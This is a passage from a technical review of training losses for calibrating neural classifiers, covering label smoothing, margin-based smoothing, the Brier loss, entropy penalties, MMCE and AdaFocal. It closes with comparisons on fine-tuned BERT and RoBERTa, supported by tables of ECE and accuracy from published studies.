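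The CIFAR-100 result does not fit the idea that the target should match the accuracy. The target for the true class was about 0.95, but the network was right only about 72% of the time. If it had given every validation image a confidence of 0.95, its ECE would have been over 20 points. Its ECE was 2.4, so its average confidence must have been close to 72%, far below the target. The network was near its target on the training images, which it had fitted, and much less certain on new ones.

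For translation, Müller and colleagues measured the calibration of next-token predictions on about 10,000 tokens, giving the transformer the correct preceding words each time. Smoothing improved both ECE and translation quality but made NLL worse, and no temperature reversed this. Part of the conflict arises because the minimiser moves up to a tenth of the probability from plausible tokens and spreads it over a vocabulary of about 30,000, most of which cannot come next. That can raise NLL by up to −log 0.9, or 0.105, with little effect on the top probability, the only one ECE uses. Better calibration does not explain the whole gain in translation quality, because temperature scaling gave the network trained on one-hot labels a similar ECE but only slightly better translations.

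The most direct test of α comes from Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, who trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with five values:

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (points) | 3.73 | 3.17 | 6.53 | 12.05 | 18.04 |
| Accuracy (%) | 65.02 | 65.78 | 65.02 | 65.39 | 65.60 |

At α = 0.3 the target was 0.70, only a few points above the network's accuracy. The matching rule would have led to roughly this α, which gave the worst calibration of the five values. The minimiser predicts the results better. For a model with an average confidence near 65%, it implies that each additional 0.1 of α should lower confidence by about 6.5 points. The measured ECE rose by 5.5 points between α = 0.1 and 0.2, and by 6.0 between 0.2 and 0.3, as expected if the network was already underconfident.

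The right α therefore depends on how overconfident the network would be without smoothing. This network started with an ECE of 3.73 points, so it had little overconfidence to remove. Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.32 points for the same architecture on the same dataset, and a network like theirs could have tolerated a larger α.

Guo, Ross and colleagues found the same dependence with α fixed at 0.05. Smoothing lowered ECE from 5.13 to 3.78 points on CIFAR-10 and from 9.89 to 6.73 on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset, it raised ECE from 10.51 to 12.51. The best temperature there fell from 1.5 to 0.6, so smoothing turned an overconfident network into an underconfident one. They attribute this change to unusually small weights and features in the last layer.

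A model's confidence on new inputs can also exceed the target. Liu and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing, which reached 98.57% accuracy and an ECE of 1.39 points, so its average confidence was at least 97.2%. If α was 0.05, as in their other experiments, the target was 95.5%, and a model this accurate that never exceeded it would have had an ECE of at least three points. Label smoothing tends to make very accurate models underconfident, but a training run may stop before this effect appears in full.

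### Tighter clusters and lost information

Label smoothing also changes the features that the classification head receives. Müller and colleagues treated each row of the head's weight matrix as a template for its class. A class's logit is higher when the input's feature vector is closer to that class's template. Smoothing trains the model to give the correct class a large logit and all other classes equal, smaller ones, so it moves each training example's feature vector towards the template for its class and makes it equally distant from the other templates.

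To see this, they chose three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through the three templates. With one-hot labels, the training examples formed broad clusters. With α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly differed, at 72.1% with one-hot labels and 72.7% with smoothing on CIFAR-100, and 80.9% with both on ImageNet. On validation images, the tight clusters spread towards the centre of the triangle, which produced the full range of confidences that accounts for the good ECE on CIFAR-100.

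The tight clusters discard information about how one example resembles other classes. With one-hot labels, some poodles lay closer than others to the cluster for tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing nearly erased these differences. They matter for knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger teacher. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, against 0.67% for one trained with one-hot labels and dropout. But the student of the smoothed teacher had an error rate of 0.91%, against 0.74% for the other teacher's student.

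That comparison changes dropout as well as the labels. A second experiment, with a ResNet-56 teaching a smaller network on CIFAR-10, isolates smoothing better. Students of a teacher trained on one-hot labels always beat students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students without a teacher, and sometimes worse, even though smoothing had made the teachers more accurate. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which of 600 training images had produced it. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to little more than the information needed to tell the two classes apart.

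*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the claim that training a teacher with label smoothing makes it unsuitable for distillation. It observes that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish.

The lost information also matters when a network is reused for another task. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that label smoothing reduced the spread of features within a class from 0.311 to 0.263. They then kept the features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on them for CIFAR-10. It reached 81.4% accuracy on features from the network trained with one-hot labels and 74.6% on features from the one trained with smoothing. This is a stronger argument against smoothing during pre-training than during fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned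 classifier usually isn't reused for another task.

Part of the harm comes from which logit the loss penalises. Zhou, Li and colleagues rewrote label smoothing as cross-entropy plus α times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. When the network picks the wrong class, this extra term still pushes the true class's logit down, which widens the gap between it and the wrong class's logit. The same imbalance can harm the ranking of predictions by confidence. Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit, whether or not that is the true class's, and it kept the transfer accuracy at 81.0%.

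### Keeping the limit without the pull

The rewritten loss also shows that the penalty increases at the same rate however small the gap is. A prediction of 0.6 needs no limit on its confidence, but label smoothing still pulls it towards equal probabilities. Liu and colleagues proposed margin-based label smoothing to remove this pull. It adds a penalty only for logits that trail the largest one by more than a margin m:

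$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

*The Devil is in the Margin* sets the penalty weight λ to 0.1 and the margin m to 6 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a gap of 6 between the top logit and all the others gives a confidence of 0.978. The loss for a training example is lowest at that confidence, because beyond it the penalty outweighs what cross-entropy gains from more confidence. Label smoothing with α = 0.05 sets a similar limit of 0.955. Unlike label smoothing, the margin loss is ordinary cross-entropy below its limit, so in a two-class task it leaves a true probability of 0.8 at 0.8.

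Liu and colleagues derived the method by arguing that label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss all push the gaps between logits towards zero. The argument is sound for label smoothing, because KL(u‖p) and the average distance from the largest logit differ by at most log K. Setting m = 0 also gave results close to label smoothing in their experiments. For focal loss, they rely on an entropy bound from Mukhoti and colleagues that is too loose to support the claim.

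The table gives their ECE in percentage points before temperature scaling. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the network for 20 Newsgroups is convolutional.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 2.79 | 3.90 | 1.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 3.17 | 2.96 | 1.64 |
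| CUB, ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 5.16 | 8.41 | 2.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 22.75 | 8.07 | 10.80 | 5.40 |

The margin loss had the lowest ECE on every dataset, with accuracy within about a point of label smoothing's. The comparison somewhat favours the margin loss, because Liu and colleagues chose m on validation data but took α and γ from earlier papers. Their test on Tiny-ImageNet shows how much ECE depends on α. On CIFAR-10, a poorly chosen margin of 20 gave an ECE of 3.05 points, slightly worse than label smoothing's.

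CUB provides the fairest evidence, because its margin of 10 was carried over from Tiny-ImageNet without further tuning. It is also the closest to fine-tuning, since the network started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, although it then trained for 200 epochs with a high initial learning rate. Label smoothing lowered ECE by 1.6 points and the margin loss lowered it by 4.0, while focal loss raised it.

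A margin does not reduce overconfidence below its limit. If a network fits every training label and is equally confident on new inputs, the margin loss lets its confidence rise to 0.978 on a ten-class task, even if its accuracy on those inputs is 80%. The pull that Liu and colleagues removed would have lowered that confidence a little further.

Label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed in 2021, directly limits the probabilities. As *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* explains, it assigns zero loss to any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of at most α. With α = 0.1, training stops raising the probability of the true class at 0.90 but, unlike label smoothing, doesn't push a higher probability back down.

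All of these methods apply one α or m to a whole dataset. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that a single α does not account for how much annotators disagree about each example. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) add that label smoothing and its margin-based version can only reduce confidence, although some training examples may need more of it. Their method uses the size of an example's feature vector as a sign of over- or underconfidence and adjusts the smoothing in either direction.

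## The Brier loss, entropy penalties and losses that target calibration directly

The Brier loss is the Brier score from the first section, used for training. Like focal loss, it slows the growth of the logits, but its minimum lies at the true probabilities, which is not the case for focal loss.

### The Brier loss

If the true distribution for an input is η, the expected Brier loss of a prediction p is

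$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[Y=k]\bigr)^2 = \sum_k (p_k-\eta_k)^2 + \sum_k \eta_k(1-\eta_k)$$

The last sum does not depend on the prediction, and the one before it is zero only when p = η, so the loss is proper.

With two classes, and p for the probability of the true class, the loss is 2(1 − p)². Its slope with respect to p is −4(1 − p), and p itself changes with the true class's logit at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

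$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}}}{\partial z_y} = -4p(1-p)^2 = 4p(1-p)\times\bigl[-(1-p)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the gradient of cross-entropy. The Brier loss multiplies it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table compares the size of the gradient on the true class's logit under three losses.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | Focal loss, γ = 1 |
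|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

On confident correct predictions, the Brier loss behaves much like a mild focal loss. It falls to 0.01 at a logit gap of about 2.6 and to 0.001 at about 3.8, compared with 4.6 and 6.9 for cross-entropy, so there is less to gain from larger logits. On confident mistakes, the Brier and focal losses differ sharply. When the true class has a predicted probability of 0.01, the Brier loss is close to its maximum of 2 and its gradient is about 25 times smaller than that of cross-entropy, whereas the focal loss gradient is about as large as that of cross-entropy. The small Brier gradient protects the network from mislabelled examples, but it also slows learning from correctly labelled examples that the network gets badly wrong.

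Learning with the Brier loss can also start slowly when there are many classes. If a network gives all K classes equal probability, the Brier gradient on the true class's logit is 2/K times that of cross-entropy. The gradients are equal for two classes, but the Brier gradient is a tenth as large for 20 classes and a hundredth as large for 200. The effect should be weaker in fine-tuning because AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels.

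*AdaFocal* (Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley, 2022) compared the Brier loss with several others, measuring ECE with bins of equal counts. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, switching from cross-entropy to the Brier loss lowered ECE from 17.17 points to 6.57 and the best temperature from 2.16 to 1.13. On Tiny-ImageNet, ECE fell from 7.81 to 3.42, but the error rate rose from 42.90% to 46.27%. Slow learning with 200 classes may explain part of this increase, but it can't explain all of it, because on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the error rate rose only from 27.08% to 28.80%.

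The first section split the Brier score into three terms. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) uses a shorter split into calibration and refinement, where refinement combines the earlier uncertainty and resolution terms. With two classes, let r be the confidence and a(r) the accuracy of the predictions made at that confidence. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-a(r))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(r)(1-a(r))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

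In the first section's example, removing all the miscalibration would lower the loss by only 2%.

On training data that a network can fit, both parts of the Brier loss reach zero at a confidence of 1. The loss then has the same optimum as cross-entropy, though the network approaches it more slowly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes much of the difference in calibration between language models and other classifiers to when training stops, which would make stopping at the right time as important as choosing a proper loss. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often continue training while the held-out loss is rising.

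### The entropy penalty

An entropy penalty makes the optimum itself less confident. Pereyra and colleagues subtract the entropy of the prediction from cross-entropy, with a weight β:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \beta H[p]$$

A two-class prediction of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.056, and a prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673. With β = 0.5, subtracting β times the entropy from the cross-entropy lowers the loss by 0.03 for the confident prediction and by 0.34 for the uncertain one. If both predictions are correct, their losses are −0.02 and 0.17, so the confident prediction still has the lower loss. A correct prediction of 0.90 has a lower loss than either, at −0.06.

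Setting the gradient to zero gives the exact optimum. For a one-hot label, with equal logits for the wrong classes, it lies where

$$p_y\,(z_y - z_j) = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The table gives the optimum for two classes, both for an example the network can fit individually and for inputs it cannot tell apart, 80% of which are positive.

| β | Optimum for a single label | Optimum when the true probability is 0.8 |
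|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The penalised loss is not proper, since it lowers confidence even when that confidence was already correct. A small β still does this, yet hardly limits confidence on labels that the network can fit. Pereyra and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only when the entropy is below a threshold, to leave uncertain predictions alone. The threshold seemed to speed up training, but most of their experiments did about as well without it. They were aiming for accuracy, and the best β ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 for translation.

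*Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain, 2018) reports that the entropy penalty lowered ECE from 16.5 to 2.3 points for a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups and from 4.3 to 1.8 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It also made highly confident predictions much rarer. A ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy gave 89% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence above 0.99. With the penalty, it gave only 7% of them such a confidence, and just 97% of those predictions were right. ECE on 20 Newsgroups also rose steeply when β moved away from its best value in either direction. This may be because β changes the limit on confidence, which falls from 0.98 to 0.78 in the table as β rises from 0.25 to 1.

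### MMCE: a calibration error without bins

Kumar and colleagues proposed adding a measure of calibration error to the loss. ECE is unsuitable for this because it jumps whenever a prediction crosses from one bin to the next, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) replaces the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are.

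The calculation starts with the error of each prediction, c − r, where c is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r is its confidence. A bin averages the errors of all predictions inside it and ignores everything outside. The kernel instead gives every pair of predictions a weight that falls smoothly with the distance between their confidences:

$$k(r_i, r_j) = e^{-|r_i - r_j|/0.4}$$

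The weight is 1 for equal confidences, 0.78 for confidences 0.1 apart and 0.29 for confidences 0.5 apart. MMCE multiplies the two errors in each pair by this weight and averages over all pairs among the m predictions:

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)$$

The products add up when nearby predictions are all overconfident, because their errors have the same sign, and cancel when right and wrong answers balance, as they would inside a bin. The first section's example has an MMCE of 2.6 points, between its ECE of 5 points with separate bins and 1 point with a single bin, because the kernel makes the overconfident and underconfident groups partly cancel.

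*h-calibration* (2025) defines MMCE equivalently as the largest average product of the error and a function of confidence, chosen from a set that the kernel determines. MMCE is therefore closely related to the smooth calibration error that Błasiok and colleagues use. Kumar and colleagues proved that MMCE is zero only under perfect calibration. In the example, a constant confidence of 0.84 would bring it to zero, so they add it to cross-entropy with a weight λ rather than using it alone.

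Suppose a training batch has 100 examples, all with a confidence of 0.99, and the network gets 90 right. The average error is −0.09, so MMCE is 0.09, and it falls if confidence drops towards 0.90. Cross-entropy still raises the confidence of the 90 correct predictions. Now suppose the network gets all 100 right. Every error is 1 minus the confidence, so MMCE is lowest at a confidence of 1, and its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy. This is true even if the network would get only 80% of new inputs right, because MMCE is computed only from the training batch. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting when training accuracy is 100%.

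The weighted MMCE gives right and wrong predictions equal total weight to compensate for the shortage of mistakes in training data. For a batch in which every prediction has confidence r, it equals |2r − 1|, whatever the accuracy, as long as the batch contains at least one mistake. A perfectly calibrated batch with confidence 0.8 therefore scores 0.6, and the score is lowest at confidence 0.5. The weighted version thus loses the guarantee of zero error at perfect calibration and acts more like a general penalty on confidence.

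The weighted version nevertheless worked much better. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE from 4.3 to 1.2 points, while the original formula lowered it only to 3.2. On 20 Newsgroups, ECE was 16.5 with cross-entropy, 15.8 with the original formula and 6.5 with the weighted one. MMCE also left more predictions with high confidence than the entropy penalty did. With MMCE, the ResNet-110 gave 72% of CIFAR-10 images a confidence above 0.99 and classified 99.7% of those correctly.

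Later comparisons did not reproduce MMCE's large gains on images. Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.52 points with MMCE on CIFAR-10, against 4.24 with cross-entropy. In *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, Wang and Golebiowski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 five times with each loss and got an average ECE of 8.71 with MMCE and 8.38 with cross-entropy. Both teams trained for up to 350 epochs, long enough for a network to fit nearly every training label. Fine-tuning may reach that point sooner. Kumar and colleagues found that MMCE improved calibration less when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model than when they trained from scratch.

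### AdaFocal: setting γ from validation data

A network still makes mistakes on validation data after it has fitted its training set, and AdaFocal uses these mistakes to adjust focal loss during training. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of γ, no single value suited all predictions. In the lowest of 15 confidence bins, γ = 3 left the network overconfident, and 4 or 5 worked better. In the middle bin, 3 was about right, and 4 and 5 made the network underconfident.

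AdaFocal therefore keeps a separate γ for each bin, starting at 1. After every epoch it sorts the validation predictions into 15 bins of equal counts and computes the average confidence C_b and accuracy A_b in each. It then updates

$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b \, e^{\lambda (C_b - A_b)}$$

with λ = 1. In the next epoch, each training example uses the γ of the bin into which the probability of its true class falls. Overconfidence raises γ, underconfidence lowers it, and a bin with no gap keeps the value it has. An earlier version set γ directly to the exponential, which brought it back to 1 as soon as the gap closed and so removed the correction that had closed it.

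Even cross-entropy sometimes leaves a network underconfident, and focal loss with a positive γ cannot correct that. When γ in a bin falls below 0.2, AdaFocal switches the bin to the inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ log p, and reverses the sign of the γ update so that underconfidence raises γ. At γ = 1, this loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by about 1.8 at p = 0.9 and by 0.87 at p = 0.1, so it widens the logit gaps of examples that the network already classifies well. Ghosh and colleagues cap γ at 20 for focal loss and at 2 for the inverse loss because training became unstable above these values.

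The table compares AdaFocal with cross-entropy and FLSD-53, the fixed schedule of Mukhoti and colleagues. The ECE values are averages over five runs, before temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, FLSD-53 | ECE, AdaFocal | Error rate, cross-entropy | Error rate, AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.24 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 4.95% | 5.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 5.64 | 1.36 | 23.30% | 22.60% |
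| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.81 | 2.86 | 2.61 | 42.90% | 45.49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.93 | 16.77 | 1.87 | 27.08% | 27.07% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 18.57 | 8.86 | 2.62 | 26.68% | 28.53% |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine-tuned BERT | 8.47 | 8.63 | 3.96 | 16.05% | 17.22% |

AdaFocal had the lowest ECE on 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The benefit of the adjustment is clearest on ImageNet, where cross-entropy already left the ResNet-50 slightly underconfident and FLSD-53 made it far more so, while AdaFocal moved most bins to the inverse focal loss. On CIFAR-10, AdaFocal raised γ to nearly 20 in the low-confidence bins and kept it close to 1 in the high-confidence ones.

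For BERT, cross-entropy and FLSD-53 gave almost the same ECE. The best temperature was 1.44 with cross-entropy, which indicates overconfidence, and 0.80 with FLSD-53, which indicates underconfidence. With AdaFocal it was 1.04. This fits the view of Charoenphakdee and colleagues that focal loss calibrates a network only when the underconfidence it causes matches the overconfidence from overfitting. AdaFocal improved calibration but made about one more mistake in every hundred documents.

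AdaFocal is less suited to fine-tuning than to long training runs for two reasons. First, γ changes slowly. The BERT model trained for only ten epochs, and if a bin is overconfident by eight points after each of them, its γ rises only from 1 to 2.2. For γ to fall from 1 to the switching point of 0.2 in that time, the bin would have to be underconfident by 16 points on average. The starting value therefore matters a great deal in a short run, unless the user raises λ. Second, a small validation set gives noisy estimates of calibration. The 900 validation documents of 20 Newsgroups leave 60 per bin, and at an accuracy of 84% the sampling error of each bin is nearly five points. That is more than half the calibration error AdaFocal had to correct, and it does not average out over training because every epoch uses the same validation documents.

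### Dual focal loss, learned γ and focal calibration loss

Focal loss ignores how the probability outside the true class is spread. In *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023), Tao, Dong and Xu add the runner-up, p_j, the largest probability below that of the true class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dual}} = -(1 - p_y + p_j)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.5. With γ = 2, the loss is 0.68 if one other class has 0.49, but only 0.18 if no other class has more than 0.01. Focal loss is 0.17 in both cases. The added term weakens focal loss's reduction, which should make the network less underconfident. The term changes little when there are only two classes, because when the true class leads, the runner-up has all the remaining probability and the loss is focal loss multiplied by 2^γ.

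Tao and colleagues reported that dual focal loss gave an ECE of 1.08 points for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and 1.79 for a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network through Euclidean Distance* (Liang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported 8.79 and 18.45 for the same kinds of network and the same loss. Both teams used a single random seed, and Liang and colleagues chose γ by their own validation. The differences are large enough to make the original figures a poor guide to what a new user would get.

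Wang and Golebiowski go further than AdaFocal by learning a γ for every training example. A small additional network takes the features that enter the classification head and outputs γ. It is trained to minimise a version of ECE that again replaces the bins with a kernel. Because this training uses held-out batches, it avoids the weakness of MMCE on fitted training data. The network is needed only during training and is then discarded. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the method lowered ECE from 8.38 points with cross-entropy to 1.94, while the error rate rose from 22.57% to 23.69%. On CIFAR-10, a learned γ without the kernel-based measure did almost as well as the full method, with an ECE of 2.18 points against 2.14. On CIFAR-100, leaving the measure out made training erratic, and the error rate averaged 28%.

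The focal calibration loss of Liang and colleagues is focal loss plus λ times the Brier loss. The sum is not strictly proper, although they state that it is for any λ above 0. At the true probabilities the gradient of the Brier term is zero but that of focal loss is not, so the minimum of the sum lies between the true probabilities and the minimum of focal loss. The Brier term therefore reduces the underconfidence of focal loss without removing it. For two classes, a true probability of 0.8 and γ = 2, the optimal prediction is 0.63 with focal loss alone, 0.67 with λ = 0.5 and 0.73 with λ = 2.

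Their results on text were mixed, and all came from convolutional networks. On AG News articles, their method had an ECE of 0.99 points, compared with 4.82 for cross-entropy. On 20 Newsgroups, its ECE was 15.35, slightly below cross-entropy's 17.92 but far above FLSD-53's 6.92.

### Training the encoder and the head separately

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) divides refinement and calibration between two stages of training. The encoder trains for 1,000 epochs with a contrastive loss, which moves the features of examples from the same class together and those of different classes apart. The encoder's weights then stay fixed while a linear head trains for 100 epochs with a classification loss plus a calibration loss. The tests included EfficientViT-M1, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100.

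With the encoder fixed, the calibration loss can change only how the head turns features into probabilities, so it cannot damage the features. But contrastive training may separate the training classes so well that a linear head can fit every label. If the head is trained on the same images, a calibration loss such as MMCE again has no misclassified examples to learn from.

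## What comparisons on fine-tuned text encoders found

Researchers developed most of these losses on networks trained from scratch, usually on images. Between 2020 and 2023, three studies compared some of the losses on fine-tuned text encoders, and their conclusions conflict. Desai and Durrett found in 2020 that label smoothing made in-domain calibration much worse. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked label smoothing above cross-entropy, ranked the Brier loss low and recommended focal loss. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, found that label smoothing helped little and got their best results with versions of the Brier loss.

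| | Desai and Durrett, 2020 | Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Kim and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | BERT, RoBERTa | BERT | RoBERTa, BERT |
| Alternatives to cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Label smoothing, focal, Brier, MMCE | Label smoothing, entropy penalty, Brier, combinations |
| Training examples per task | 73,547 to 549,368 | 25,000 to 392,702 | 4,900 to 9,100, or a tenth of that |
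| Epochs | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | 10 |
| α for label smoothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, whichever gave the best accuracy |
| Test data | In-domain and out-of-domain | In-domain and out-of-domain | In-domain |

### Label smoothing in and out of domain

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. In SNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it predicts whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In SWAG, it predicts which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible. Each task also had an out-of-domain test set: MNLI, which covers more genres than SNLI; TwitterPPDB, which contains pairs of tweets; and HellaSWAG, a harder successor to SWAG. They did no tuning beyond early stopping.

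The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs. The first three test sets are in-domain and the last three are out-of-domain.

| Test set | BERT, cross-entropy | BERT, label smoothing | RoBERTa, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.12 → 8.37 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 8.70 |
| QQP | 2.71 → 0.97 | 6.33 → 8.16 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 6.11 → 8.69 |
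| SWAG | 2.49 → 0.85 | 10.01 → 10.89 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 8.81 → 11.40 |
| MNLI | 7.03 → 3.61 | 3.74 → 4.05 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 4.50 → 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 → 7.15 | 6.30 → 5.78 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 8.91 → 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 → 12.83 | 5.73 → 5.34 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.14 → 2.23 |

Label smoothing raised the in-domain ECE in all six cases, by 3.6 to 7.5 points. Desai and Durrett divided α among the wrong classes only, which makes their 0.1 stronger than the same value under the α/K convention. A calibrated model with accuracy a that moves to the minimum of this loss becomes underconfident by

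$$\alpha\,a - \frac{\alpha\,(1-a)}{K-1}$$

For BERT this comes to 8.5 points on SNLI, 8.1 on QQP and 7.3 on SWAG, compared with measured values of 7.1, 6.3 and 10.0. The cross-entropy models were already close to calibrated, so smoothing seems to have made them underconfident by roughly the amount the softened labels imply.

Out of domain, label smoothing lowered ECE in five of the six cases. Accuracy was much lower on this data, especially on HellaSWAG, where BERT answered only 34.48% of the questions correctly and guessing would give 25%. Cross-entropy left the models overconfident, and smoothing helped by lowering their confidence. The exception was RoBERTa on MNLI, where smoothing raised ECE from 3.62 to 4.50 points. RoBERTa's accuracy there was still 78.79% and its ECE under cross-entropy was already low, so there was less overconfidence to remove.

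Label smoothing's most striking result, cutting RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 points, depends on which questions were in the test set. Desai and Durrett split the public development set in half and tested on one half. With cross-entropy, RoBERTa answered 41.68% of the test half correctly but 59.03% of the other half, where its ECE was 5.71. BERT's ECE was 12.62 on the test half and 2.24 on the other. Two random halves of about 5,000 questions each should differ in accuracy by about a point, so these halves probably contained different kinds of question. On the easier half, smoothing had little miscalibration to correct in BERT.

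### Why temperature scaling made the smoothed models worse

Temperature scaling lowered the in-domain ECE of the cross-entropy models to about one point, but raised it for every smoothed model. This is odd because a temperature of 1 leaves a model unchanged, so a search that includes 1 and measures ECE correctly should not raise it, apart from sampling error. Sampling error is unlikely to explain increases in all six smoothed models, some of them above two points.

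Desai and Durrett tried every temperature from 0.01 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01 on the in-domain development set and, according to their appendix, evaluated the calibration error at each step. Their results do not fit a search that compared confidence with the true labels, which would have chosen a temperature below 1 for an underconfident model and lowered its ECE. The results also do not fit the usual method, minimising NLL on the true labels, which would also have raised the model's confidence.

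One possible explanation is that Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature of the smoothed models to smoothed labels, though they do not say so and this is an inference from the numbers. The best temperature would then bring average confidence close to the smoothed target and preserve the underconfidence. By the formula above, the ECE after scaling would be about 8.5 for BERT and 8.7 for RoBERTa on SNLI (reported as 8.37 and 8.70), and about 8.1 and 8.2 on QQP (reported as 8.16 and 8.69). On SWAG, however, the formula gives 7.3 and 7.7, far below the reported 10.89 and 11.40, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

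They may instead have reused the cross-entropy models' temperatures, but this fits the results less well. BERT's temperature on SNLI was 1.20, which would lower a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.85 and raise the smoothed model's ECE to around 12 points, not 8.37. Whatever the cause, these rows are poor evidence that temperature scaling cannot fix a smoothed model's calibration, because a temperature below 1, fitted to the true labels, should have removed much of the underconfidence.

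### Five losses on BERT

Xiao and colleagues compared more losses but gave the results as bar charts without exact values. They fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDb film reviews, MNLI and SWAG, and tested it out of domain on Yelp restaurant reviews, SNLI and HellaSWAG. They chose the learning rate on validation data and ran each setting six times. For focal loss they used FLSD-53, Mukhoti and colleagues' schedule, which sets γ to 5 or 3. The table summarises their description of the charts.

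| Loss | Calibration relative to the other losses | Test data with the lower ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Worse | In-domain |
| Brier loss | Worse | Out-of-domain |
| Focal loss (FLSD-53) | Better | In-domain |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Better | Out-of-domain |
| MMCE | Better | In-domain |

An ECE that falls on harder data suggests that the model was underconfident in-domain, because the drop in accuracy brings accuracy closer to confidence. For label smoothing, this agrees with Desai and Durrett, whose smoothed BERT had an ECE of 10.01 points on SWAG and 5.73 on HellaSWAG. For the Brier loss, a plausible reason for the underconfidence is that the gradient is small on examples the model already classifies well, so the logits may not have grown enough within five epochs with early stopping.

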